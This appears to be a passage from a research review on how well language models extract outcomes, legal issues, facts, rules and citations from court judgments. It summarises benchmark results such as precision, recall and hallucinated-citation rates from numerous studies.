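The six labels also don't include powers. One of the sample sentences lets the landlord keep a lease in effect after the tenant has abandoned the property. Sancheti and colleagues treat this "may" as a permission, but it is a power because the landlord's choice continues the tenant's duty to pay rent.

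Precision can fall even when a system moves from one statute to another. An older system by Sleimi and colleagues combined grammatical rules with machine learning to label modalities, actors, conditions and similar elements in legislation. Its precision was 97.2% on Luxembourg's traffic laws but 82.4% on five other areas of legislation, although recall stayed above 92%.

Recent language models need no such rules, but they can still rely too heavily on particular words. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) tested this on everyday moral and commonsense sentences. On the commonsense set, GPT-4o found an obligation in 2% of sentences without a word such as "must" and in 98% of those with one. It also found an obligation in 98% of sentences with a negated form such as "must not", though these answers may be correct because "must not" expresses a prohibition. In a judgment, a model might wrongly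 find an obligation in a sentence like "the tenant argues that the landlord must pay", where "must" shows only what the tenant wants.

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) turns legal text into logical rules. One early output made closing a complaint obligatory once the consumer had consented, although the law only permitted it. The error disappeared after changes to the prompt. A subtler error was joining conditions with "and" where the law had "or". In the deposit case, that could make a tenant prove two things when either would be enough.

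By late 2026, researchers were using language models for this work on a large scale. *DOCKET* (2026) extracts obligations, permissions and prohibitions from proposed and final US federal regulations. Its prompt requires each one to apply to a specific actor and to come with its exact wording and section number, which a checker can search for. But regulations apply to types of people, such as employers or importers, so the model never has to determine whether a particular person, such as Lindner, broke the rule.

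### Outcomes as labels

Most of the evidence from judgments concerns outcomes. Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues asked GPT-4 to extract eight fields from each of 260 employment judgments. A legal expert, supervised by a law professor, marked every answer as right or wrong.

| Field | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Facts | 94.2% |
| Claims | 98.1% |
| Statutes and rules cited | 100% |
| Precedents cited | 100% |
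| Outcome in words | 99.6% |
| Outcome as one of four labels | 91.2% |
| Detailed order and remedies | 99.6% |
| Reasons | 99.6% |

These scores are high for a model from 2023, but 163 of the 260 judgments were only a single page. A judgment that short may contain no facts at all, and GPT-4 was marked correct for reporting that there were none. Only 124 cases had enough information to help train a system to predict outcomes.

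GPT-4 did worst on the simplest field, in which it had to choose between "claimant wins", "claimant loses", "claimant partly wins" and "other". The marking probably explains this. A free-text outcome could use any accurate and complete wording, but the label had to follow one convention throughout. An accuracy of 91.2% means about 23 errors, and 16 of them came from labelling a withdrawn claim "other" when the convention was "claimant loses", not from misreading the judgment. A researcher studying how often workers enforce their rights would want "claimant loses", while a lawyer assessing the strength of a claim might prefer to exclude the case.

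The labels also omit much of what Weber would want to know. A claimant who recovered only part of the money claimed still "wins", because tribunal judgments often omit the sum originally claimed. If an employer succeeds on a counterclaim, the label is "claimant loses", which doesn't show that the claimant may now owe the employer something. In one of the worked examples, GPT-4 answered "claimant partly wins" although the tribunal had rejected the wage claim and part of a second claim, left the rest of the second claim for a later hearing, and awarded nothing. Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues present this as a successful extraction, but it seems inconsistent with their own convention that a claim going forward to a hearing counts as "other". Separate labels for each legal issue, the unit that Piccioli and colleagues use, would preserve more of this information.

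Other problems came from the structure of the litigation. Early versions of the prompt led GPT-4 to include claims that the tribunal had decided in a previous judgment, which could make it record a win as a partial win. An explicit instruction fixed this. In a case with 14 claimants, GPT-4 gave the outcomes of only the first two and wrote that the others could be set out in the same way, and no instruction fixed that problem.

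In 26 cases the tribunal applied a rule that lets it decide without hearing an employer who has not responded or does not contest the claim. In ten of them, GPT-4's output showed this only by including the rule's number in the list of statutes. Someone reading only the extracted facts and reasons would see that the worker had a right to the money, but not that the tribunal had relied on this rule.

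*The Judge Variable*, the French custody study, had a much narrower task. For each child, Llama 3.3 70B recorded where the child lived before and after the appeal, choosing between mother, father, joint and other. The study's author annotated 500 rulings as the answer key. On the appeal court's decision, the prompt used for the full dataset had an F1 of 0.94 for custody to the father, 0.95 for the mother and 0.90 for joint custody. Third-year law students scored about the same.

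That comparison is approximate, since the students' scores cover 341 rulings and the model's cover 474. The model scored 0.81, 0.86 and 0.77 on the trial court's decision, while the students scored 0.74, 0.80 and 0.77. An appeal judgment may describe several earlier rulings, some of them reversed, and the reader has to find the one in force just before the appeal. A longer prompt raised the model's scores to 0.92, 0.93 and 0.90, so much of the weakness came from the instructions.

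The form in *The Judge Variable* also had fields for the monthly child support and the parent who pays it. These fields come much closer to stating who owes what to whom, but the accuracy tables cover only where the child lives.

Plain outcomes seem very easy for newer models to extract. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used two models to sort Canadian refugee decisions, and their outcome labels differed in one of 555 cases. Both models could be wrong where their labels match, but shared mistakes about who won seem unlikely to be common. It was harder to establish whether the person had claimed refugee status in time, and the answer was "unclear" in 172 of the 555 cases.

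### Stating who owes what to whom

Assigning a fixed label is easier for a model than stating a right in free text. The model only has to choose from a short list, and even a program that always answered "mother" would be correct for 67% of the French rulings. A court also usually puts its decision in a predictable place. To state Weber's right in full, a model has to identify the holder, counterparty, content, condition and source correctly, and may have to collect them from different parts of the judgment. Even if it identified each part correctly 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all five correct in only 77% of cases.

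Free statements are also harder to mark, because people disagree about what a correct answer contains. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, used models from the GPT-5 family to extract details from Slovak criminal judgments. In drink- and drug-driving cases, 52% of the extracted values were correct at first, and 70% were correct after the researchers revised the instructions. One detail was the status of the driver's licence, which is close to a permission in the legal sense. Under the first instructions, two law students agreed on it no more often than chance would predict (kappa −0.03). With better definitions their kappa was 0.57, although practice may have helped too. GPT-5.6-terra then reached a kappa of 0.51 against the final reference answers. In cases of driving despite a ban, the instructions set fixed categories and formats from the start,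 and agreement was high for most details.

With long case files, models most often err by leaving things out. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 US civil rights cases and compared the results with experts' summaries, using a 26-item checklist that includes the remedies sought. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.55. Settlements were among the items models missed most often, which is serious because a settlement can give someone money without a court recognising a right to it. Some omissions probably reflect choices about what belongs in a summary, since extracting the checklist piece by piece raised recall by an average of 28 points over the top models' summaries.

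Very little of this work directly tests whether models can identify rights in judgments. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of whether recent models can find Hohfeld's eight positions in court decisions, or distinguish rights claimed from rights recognised. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap in international human rights law, where no benchmark tests reasoning based on the structure of obligations, and proposes a benchmark to fill it.

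*LexRel*, the benchmark of Chinese civil cases, comes closest to testing whether models can extract rights and duties. A model reads the facts that the court accepted and first chooses among 265 types of legal relation, such as a loan contract. It then fills in the subject (the parties), the object (what the relation concerns) and the content (the rights and duties). o3-mini reached a micro-F1 of 0.762 on the first step and 0.382 on the second. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.258 on the second step, and GPT-4o scored 0.224. In 28.6% of its predictions, o3-mini also treated an ordinary connection between people as a legal relation.

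Cai and colleagues withheld the court's reasoning from the models, so the low scores partly reflect the difficulty of deriving rights from facts. Extracting rights from a complete judgment should be easier. The reference answers also don't always match what a court would order. In one example, a model loses credit for listing a loan of 30,000 yuan without the 2% monthly interest. The omission is real, but the reference answer follows the terms of the contract, and the lender had transferred only 26,400 yuan. The only support in the facts for the rest having been paid in cash is the lender's own statement. In another, a tyre seller had sued only for the price, but the reference answer adds a right to interest for late payment.

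Another weakness is that, for contracts, the subject field lists all the parties together, so only the free-text content shows who owes whom. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers, and a human expert who checked 193 of its comparisons found that it was right on 95.4% of the subjects but only 81.0% of the contents. If a model wrote that the lender owed the borrower, the mistake would appear only in the field that DeepSeek-V3 grades least reliably.

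## Breaking a judgment into issues, facts and reasoning

A judgment often decides several legal issues, and a model that mixes them up could apply the 30-day period for Lindner's list to Marta Weber's appeal. Piccioli and colleagues reduce this risk by having the model write a separate record for each issue. Their pipeline for Italian tax courts, published in July 2026, processed 328,605 judgments for about $1,150.

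### From a judgment to a set of records

The pipeline has four stages:

1. Programs convert each judgment to plain text. They discard judgments that are too short to contain much reasoning, and those in which the case ended without a decision on the merits.
2. A program looks for the heading above the court's reasons. If the reasons are shorter than 4,100 characters, or the program can't find the heading, the model DeepSeek V3-0324 writes the complete records in response to a single prompt.
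3. Longer judgments take two steps. The first prompt produces a list of issues, each with its question, outcome and summary. The model then receives the judgment again, once for each issue, and fills in the facts, references and reasoning.
4. Other programs check the format and compare the legal references with the text of the judgment.

Piccioli and colleagues added the two-step version because DeepSeek V3-0324 seemed to keep its answers near a certain length. When a judgment needed a longer answer, the model wrote too little about each issue and left some issues out.

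One of their examples is a case from Teramo about a snail farmer who bought a tractor before the farm had produced anything. The record looks like this, in shortened form:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Whether a new farm that is not yet productive can deduct the VAT on a tractor |
| Outcome | It can; the label says "taxpayer" |
| Factual premises | The farmer started in 2020 and bought the tractor in 2022 to prepare the land and obtain feed; the tax agency refused a refund; the farmer supplied invoices and a company register extract |
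| Legal references | Articles 4 and 5 of the VAT decree, an article of the Civil Code, and Italian and EU decisions |
| Citation reasons | EU decisions allow deductions for investments in a future business |
| Court's reasoning | The tractor serves the planned farming, so the deduction does not depend on the farm having started to sell anything |
| Summary | About 100 words on all of the above |

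Each question must consist of "whether" plus a clause and make sense to someone who hasn't read the judgment. About 10% of the questions were in the wrong form, so a second model corrected them.

The record follows the legal syllogism fairly closely, but its major premise only cites "Articles 4 and 5" and doesn't state the rule's conditions. Those may appear under the citation reasons or the court's reasoning, so a reader who wants to check the subsumption has to piece them together.

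### Checking the references against the source

The citation filter tries three ways of finding a reference in the judgment. It first looks for the same wording, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. If that fails, a parser called Linkoln converts the reference and the judgment's own citations to standard identifiers, so that different citations of the same law match. Finally, the filter looks for the document's number within 100 characters of the year. A reference that passes any of these tests stays in the record.

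General principles, such as proportionality, have no number or identifier, so the project's two experts compiled a list of 182 accepted principles with their usual variants. A principle stays only if it is on the list and its wording appears in the judgment.

In the 50 judgments that the experts checked, the model produced 264 references, of which 31 (11.7%) counted as hallucinated. The rate was 69% for principles (20 of 29) and 4.7% for all other references (11 of 235). But 12 of the 20 hallucinated principles were expressions that appeared in the judgment but weren't legal principles. The model invented the other 19 hallucinated references, about 7% of the total.

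The filter removed 29 of the 31 hallucinated references and 7 valid ones. That left 228 references, 2 of them (0.9%) hallucinated. Both were invented court decisions whose number and year happened to match figures in the judgment, although the court named was wrong.

This check is effective and easy to run, but it covers only the list of references. In the tractor case, according to the summary, the judge referred to Article 30 of the VAT decree, which is not on the list. Either the list is incomplete or the summary is wrong, and the filter would detect neither error. It also doesn't check whether a reference that appears in the judgment is relevant to the issue.

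### Results on 50 judgments

The two experts, both with doctorates in tax law, listed the issues in each judgment before looking at the model's answer. They both annotated 20 of the judgments and divided the other 30 between them.

| Measure | Model against each expert | Expert against expert |
|---|---|---|
| Issues: precision, 35 judgments per expert | 94% and 94% | |
| Issues: recall, 35 judgments per expert | 70% and 82% | |
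| Issues: F1, 20 shared judgments | 73% and 84% | 88% |
| Citations: F1, 20 shared judgments | 75% and 74% | 97% |

Only 4 of the 78 issues the model identified were spurious. It missed far more, although the exact share is uncertain. The 95% interval for recall is 54% to 88% against one expert and 68% to 96% against the other. The share missed also depends on how finely the expert divides a judgment. In the judgments both experts reviewed, one found 47 issues and the other found 37, all of which were among the 47.

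The model's misses were concentrated in a few judgments with many issues. When Piccioli and colleagues calculated recall for each judgment and averaged the results, it rose to 86% and 92%. Their instructions probably caused some of the misses. In the Italian prompt for shorter judgments, they asked for "one or at most two" main issues, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would still miss at least three issues in a judgment with five. They chose this wording to reduce the number of invented issues, accepting lower recall in return.

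The gap between the model and the experts is much wider for citations. Most of the model's wrong citations appeared in the judgment but did not help decide the issue. The score also somewhat overstates the model's performance, because it excludes citations for issues the model missed altogether.

Linkoln alone may be better than a language model at finding all the relevant citations in a judgment. When applied to the court's reasons in 31 of the judgments, it found 96% of the citations that one expert considered relevant and 88% of those the other did, while the model found 77% and 78%. But Linkoln also returned more irrelevant citations, and the main reason to use the model is to connect citations with particular issues, which Linkoln can't do.

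The experts also checked the model's explanations of why the court had cited something, and found about 80% of them faithful. An unfaithful explanation can reverse the meaning of a citation. If a court mentions an earlier case only to distinguish it, a model might report that the court followed it. The filter would miss this error because the case does appear in the judgment.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave the facts an average of 4.68, the reasoning 4.78 and the outcomes 4.89. They rated only issues that were in the judgment, so the scores don't reflect whether a record omitted any issues, even the decisive one.

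Piccioli and colleagues chose DeepSeek V3-0324 for its low price. When they informally tried several models on 10 decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave better results but cost roughly 20 times as much. A stronger model would probably miss fewer issues, but they did not measure how many fewer.

### Why missed issues are harder to notice

An omitted issue is harder to detect than an invented one. If a record of Weber's appeal includes the issue "whether the landlord owes interest", which the court never discussed, a reader who doubts it can search the judgment for "interest" and find nothing. But if the court dismissed the appeal because it was late, and added that Weber would otherwise have had a right to the deposit, a record containing only the deposit issue will make it look as though Weber won. Every statement in that record may be accurate, and nothing in it would lead the reader to search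 for a deadline. The only sure way to find the omission is to read the whole judgment, which the record was meant to make unnecessary.

Using another model as a reviewer does not easily solve this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested model graders on medical notes, where a similar problem arises. They made pairs of notes that differed by one planted error and recorded how often a grader scored the flawed note lower; guessing would give 50%. Graders did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

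Fox and colleagues think the reason is that an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. They got better results by telling the model to list the facts in the consultation first and then look for each one in the note. Even so, their most sensitive method flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, along with 6% of the complete notes. They cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people with access to the source may not share this weakness, but a lawyer who reads only the extracted record lacks that access.

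The same asymmetry appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three models from the older Qwen2.5 family reviewed answer keys for word-meaning tasks. They caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries that the researchers had added, but only 10% to 38% of the correct entries that the researchers had deleted. The largest model scored best on deletions, partly because it suggested so many additions, including more than five unsupported entries for every key that was already complete.

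*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models detect missing text much better when a placeholder marks the gap. Records of judgments could similarly have fixed fields for admissibility, merits and costs, so that an omission would leave a visible blank. This would not help when a judgment has two issues on the merits and the model finds only one.

Omissions are also the main problem in summaries of judgments. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, had eight small open models summarise 1,049 Canadian judgments in which experts had marked the issues, reasons and conclusions. They then checked each summary for the individual facts in the marked passages. Depending on the model, 28% to 47% of the facts were missing, while only 3% to 6% were wrong. The marked passages made up less than 8% of the text, and the models drew mostly on the beginning and end of each judgment. The summaries covered conclusions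 better than issues or reasons.

Newer models have improved on this only moderately. In a follow-up study, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026), GPT-5-mini's summaries of about 250 words covered about 74% of the important content. Leaving out a fact on which the decision depends is harder to justify in the record of an issue than in a short summary.

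### Separating facts from legal evaluation

"Lindner posted the list on 10 April" states a fact, while "Lindner posted the list too late" applies the 30-day rule to that fact. If a model puts the second sentence among the facts, the minor premise includes the subsumption, and a reader can no longer check that step.

Facts seem easy to extract from Slovak criminal verdicts because the court describes what the offender did in one long passage. The passage usually follows words meaning "is found guilty that", and it ends at *teda* ("thus"), which introduces the legal classification. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini Flash 2.0 these markers, a definition and several examples, and told it to copy the passage exactly. They compared its results with those of programs that search for fixed patterns, using 400 verdicts annotated by law students.

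| Method | Found a passage | At least 95% match with the annotators' passage |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search patterns | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Advanced search patterns | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 98.75% | 91.75% |
| Advanced patterns, then Gemini if they fail | 99.5% | 92.0% |

The advanced patterns did almost as well as Gemini because they relied on the unusual spacing between the letters of key phrases in Slovak verdicts, so this approach would be of little use in other countries. Gemini returned nothing for five verdicts, which were either too long or triggered the provider's safety filter, probably by mentioning drugs and similar subjects. On a separate set of 200 difficult verdicts, Gemini reached a 95% match in 84% of cases and failed completely in 12%, mostly because the passage took a form that the prompt had not described.

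Gemini also made small changes while copying. Only 26 of 100 passages were identical to the source, although 97 matched it by at least 95%. Bendová and colleagues therefore used the model's answer only to locate the passage, and stored the court's own words. This removes invented text but doesn't correct errors in where the passage starts and ends. Gemini sometimes continued past the end of the facts and sometimes stopped too early.

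Even a perfect copy can contain legal evaluation. In one of their examples, a man hit another on the head with a shovel after an argument. The court's description gives the time, the place, the injuries and the 20 days of treatment, then adds that he attacked a part of the body that is important for life. That assessment helps to explain why the court convicted him of attempting a more serious offence, and a correct extraction includes it because it comes before *teda*. Another description gives the fact that a mother's children missed 93 and 194 hours of school, but also says that she thereby exposed them to the danger of neglect "through negligence", which is a condition of the offence.

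These passages are still valuable because they contain only what the court accepted, not everything the parties alleged. But to use them as minor premises, someone has to remove the court's conclusions.

### A graph from facts to law

In *Capturing Legal Reasoning Paths from Facts to Law in Court Judgments*, Kondo, Matsuoka and colleagues (2025) try to make this separation explicit. They used GPT-4o to turn the reasoning in 648 Japanese administrative judgments into a knowledge graph, a network of linked items, each labelled as a provision, a norm, a fact or an application. Two legal experts checked the labels in 57 sections of the judgments. The examples below come from a case about a person who had acquired a second nationality.

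| Item | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision: the source of law | Article 11 of the Nationality Act | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Norm: the rule the court derives from it | A person who voluntarily acquires a foreign nationality loses Japanese nationality | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Fact: what happened | The plaintiff acquired the nationality of Country A through a document the parents had submitted | 0.99 | 0.99 |
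| Application: the norm applied to the fact | The acquisition was voluntary | 1.00 | 0.87 |

A lawyer would most want to see how the rule is applied to the facts, because it isn't obvious that a person acquires a nationality voluntarily when their parents file the papers. Listing "the plaintiff voluntarily acquired a foreign nationality" as a fact would hide this difficult question.

GPT-4o rarely made that mistake. Kondo and colleagues found that it distinguished facts from applications much better when each prompt began with an overview of the case. They also gave it a worked example from an invented law about Martians, so that if the word "Martian" appeared in the output, they would know the model had copied the example instead of learning from it.

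The model had more trouble separating applications from norms. It missed 9 of 69 applications, mainly because it labelled them as norms. Kondo and colleagues don't consider this a failure, since an application presupposes a norm and they had written the prompt with this in mind. But it is a serious error for a legal syllogism. In one of their cases, a court held that a plaintiff who lived 556 metres from a planned development was not affected directly enough to sue. This application concerns one person and one site, but labelling it as a norm could turn it into a distance limit for everyone.

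The way courts write makes this confusion likely. According to *SG-LegalCite* (2026), which extracts legal principles from Singapore judgments, courts rarely state a principle in a self-contained sentence. They usually embed it among comparisons with other cases, factual distinctions and policy arguments.

Links between the items are harder than the items themselves. The experts checked these in 92 sections:

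| Link | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Provision to norm | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Norm to application | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Fact to application | 0.95 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o often found the main norm behind an application but left out others that supported or limited it. In the deposit case, it might link the landlord's duty to the 30-day rule but miss the rule that defines "sends". A complete path from a provision to a fact needs all three links. If errors in the links were independent, about 73% of the extracted paths would be fully correct.

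Kondo and colleagues also used the graph to find the legal provisions relevant to a given fact. Their program finds the most similar fact elsewhere in the graph and returns the provisions linked to it. About 40% of the provisions it returned were correct, and it found 40% of the correct provisions. When GPT-4o received similar passages from the judgments instead, 6% of the provisions it returned were correct, and it found 35% of the correct provisions.

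This comparison favours the graph, because the correct answers also came from the graph. When the program looked up a fact, it ignored that fact's own links, but it apparently could still use other facts from the same judgment, which often lead to the same provision. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the graph would work for a new case.

The order of difficulty is similar for American judgments. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025) compares models' annotations of negligence opinions with those of law students. The models did better on facts and outcomes than on relevant precedents and the application of law to facts. Only one student annotated each opinion, so some of the difference may come from passages that lawyers would also disagree about.

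### Questions about Canadian cases

*CaseLaw*, from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, tests models with questions about recent Canadian judgments. A model may have to choose the most relevant precedent for a situation, or explain a term using only excerpts from the documents. Some questions require several cases, a calculation or a chronology. Vals AI keeps the questions private, and wrote harder ones for the current, second version after models had reached almost 90% on the first.

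These are some of the scores on its page, which it last updated on 4 May 2026:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 79.31% |
| GPT 5.1 | 73.42% |
| GPT 4.1 | 69.88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.38% |
| GPT 5.5 | 66.24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.84% |

Vals AI has since archived the test and no longer runs it on new models because it considers performance "saturated". The term usually means that models score close to perfect, but the best model here still got about a fifth of the answers wrong, and Vals AI writes on the same page that there is significant room for improvement.

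The ranking is also odd, since GPT 4.1 did better than the much newer GPT 5.5. The test set has only 104 questions, so small differences may be due to chance. GPT 5.1, the model grader since November 2025, may also favour answers that resemble its own. These scores are therefore a poor guide to which model reads judgments best, and probably understate what the strongest models of December 2026 can do.

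The errors are more informative than the ranking. Vals AI reports that models often found only some of the relevant passages and relied on general knowledge, despite instructions to use the documents. Relying on general knowledge can make an omission even harder to notice. In the deposit case, a model might overlook the paragraph in which the court defines "sends" and use the word's ordinary meaning instead. Its answer would still contain a definition, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the court's was missing.

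## Finding the rule that governs the case

A model can get the major premise from its training, from legal texts retrieved for the question, or from the judgment it is reading. It can make four errors with any of these sources. Suppose Marta Weber asks a model which rule covers the deposit for her flat.

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule does not exist | The model cites a section that no legislature ever passed | Look up the section |
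| It exists but says something else | The model cites the right section but gives the landlord 60 days | Read the section |
| It is no longer good law | The model gives the 60-day period from before an amendment | Check for later amendments and decisions |
| It is real and current but does not govern the case | The model applies the rule for commercial leases | Compare the scope of the rule with the facts |

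### Rules from memory

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) was an early test of models' recall of court cases. The general-purpose models it tested hallucinated at least 58% of the time, as Demir reports in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), but they are long out of date.

Later work found much lower hallucination rates, but they did not fall steadily with each new model generation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked over 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

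GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases, while later models cited more cases per document and more obscure ones. But the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and made the fewest errors, so obscurity alone doesn't explain the recent rise. The series ends in late 2025, so it can't show how often the strongest models of December 2026 invent cases. It also excludes real cases cited for points they don't support.

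A model may also reproduce outdated law. In 2022 South Korea split its fire-safety code into two new codes. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-4o often gave the obsolete standards, and that commercial search engines often ranked the old code first.

Chae and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that each depend on two linked provisions. Without the provisions in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 66.6% correctly and the open model Qwen3-32B answered 60.5% correctly. With both provisions in the prompt, their scores rose to 85.2% and 86.1%. Providing the text affected accuracy far more than the choice between these two models did.

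### Rules from retrieved texts

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and giving the model the results along with the question. It works only if the search finds the right texts, and part of a statute's rule is often in another statute.

One of the real questions that Chae and colleagues collected is whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area of a "windowless floor", a classification that can require sprinklers and other equipment. A search easily finds the fire-safety decree that defines a windowless floor. But the decree takes its method of measuring floor area from building rules, which don't resemble the question much.

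The best search method found 54.7% of the relevant provisions in its first ten results and 74.6% in its first fifty. It followed the citations in the provisions it had already found and ranked the cited provisions higher. This added 4.6 percentage points to a weaker search model's top-ten result but only 0.9 points to a stronger model's.

A good model should detect when the search has missed something. To test this, Chae and colleagues withheld the second provision and added the option "cannot be determined", which was then the correct answer. GPT-4o chose it 72.1% of the time, while four open models did so 43% to 54% of the time. Further training on legal texts made the two Qwen3 models better at answering with complete information but worse at detecting that information was missing.

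Demir found a similar problem with case law. The test uses 5,314 passages from US court opinions in which the description of a cited case's holding (what the court decided) is blank. A model has to choose the right holding from a list or answer that none fits. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was that none fits. Six language models chose a holding anyway, in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of these passages. Most of the six are small or cheap models, and they ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might do better.

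Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly chose a holding in 30% of the altered passages. However, it answered "none" in 26% of the passages that included the right holding, compared with less than 8% for every language model. This trade-off may be worthwhile in legal research, since an unnecessary "none" means one more lookup for a lawyer, while a wrong holding can end up in a court filing.

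### Rules drawn from the judgment itself

When a model has the judgment, it can extract the rule from the court's reasons. The rule should be a general statement of law, such as "a landlord who sends the list after day 30 must return the deposit", not a conclusion about Weber and Lindner.

In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) had two open models, GPT-OSS and the much smaller OLMo-3, write a legal proposition for each of 50 paragraphs from ten decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The models were given the passages that each paragraph cited as context. A law student and a researcher with a doctorate in law considered 95 of the 100 propositions formally valid. The other five failed because they didn't state a norm.

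| Quality, from 1 to 3 | Established cases | Recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the source | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| Independence from the facts of the case | 2.98 | 2.95 |
| Generality | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conciseness | 2.58 | 2.38 |
| Independence from the wording of the source | 2.52 | 2.11 |
| Overall | 2.66 | 2.35 |

Xu and colleagues included five well-known decisions and five recent ones because models might have memorised discussions of the famous cases. The experts rated propositions from established cases higher overall, but among the individual qualities only conciseness and independence from the source differed significantly. Fidelity hardly differed, so there is little sign that the models misread recent decisions more often. A small difference would be hard to detect, though, because nearly every proposition got full marks for fidelity. With only five decisions in each group, the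 overall gap could also come from how those judgments were written.

Model graders were of limited use here. OLMo-3 and a legal model, SaulLM, gave every proposition the highest score. GPT-OSS's scores agreed closely with the experts' overall but did not differ significantly between established and recent cases.

### False citations in briefs

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed many documents with false citations, and some of those citations have appeared in court orders. The Italian citation filter checks a list of references extracted from a judgment. Checking a brief is harder because the checker first has to find each cited case.

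Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short texts for this task. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appellate briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are language models' descriptions of holdings, written for *Large Legal Fictions*. Liu and colleagues checked these 300 by hand and found only 42 correct.

The models worked as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. This is the share of each kind of error that two of them found:

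| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation has a changed word or two | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |

With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors overall, up from 58.2% without them, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found 62.8% of the errors, and about three quarters of its warnings were correct. Both would probably have a higher share of false alarms in ordinary briefs, where fewer citations would be wrong.

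Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test set included 132 genuine citations that could not be found there. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and verified 40 through other sources. Page numbers are also hard to check because, for many cases, only commercial databases have them.

GPT-5's warnings also led Liu and colleagues to more than ten genuine mistakes that lawyers had made in the briefs, such as "Gieg v. DRR" for "Gieg v. DDR". Agents could therefore help check a draft if someone has time to go through the false alarms. The excerpts were easy in one respect, since half contained at most two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had over 1,000.

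### Real cases that do not support the claim

Even with the right page in front of it, a model may not notice that the page doesn't support the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a paragraph with one citation marked, together with the text of the cited page. In some examples Verma had replaced the case with an unrelated one, and the models caught 93% to 100% of these. In others Verma had changed only the page number, so that the citation led to a different part of the same case. The models missed many of those:

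| Model | Wrong pages caught, court opinions | False alarms | Wrong pages caught, briefs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |

"False alarms" means the share of valid citations that the model rejected. GPT-4o appears to catch wrong pages well, but it rejected half of the valid citations in briefs. Opus 4.6 had few false alarms but missed more wrong pages than any other model.

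When models missed an error, it was usually because the cited page discussed the same topic as the claim. If Weber's lawyer cited a page about deposits to support the 30-day limit, a model might accept it even though the page dealt only with interest. Telling models to check for support on the cited page helped them catch more errors but also increased false alarms. Some of the pages counted as wrong may support the claim. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the expected answers 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs.

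Models do much better when asked whether a whole decision supports a claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used a model to generate most of 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The decisions supported some claims, contradicted others, and gave no basis for the rest. The best models were up to 97% accurate. Missing support was harder for them to recognise than contradiction, much as omissions are hard for model graders to detect. The hardest claims mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cited.

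### Rules that are no longer good law

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. In each pair, the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one, meaning that courts should no longer follow it. The models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and had three tasks:

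1. Name the case or cases that this decision overruled.
2. Say whether the later case overruled the earlier one. The answer is always "true".
3. Say whether the earlier case overruled the later one. The answer is always "false".

For the second and third tasks, models could also answer "unknown".

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
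| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
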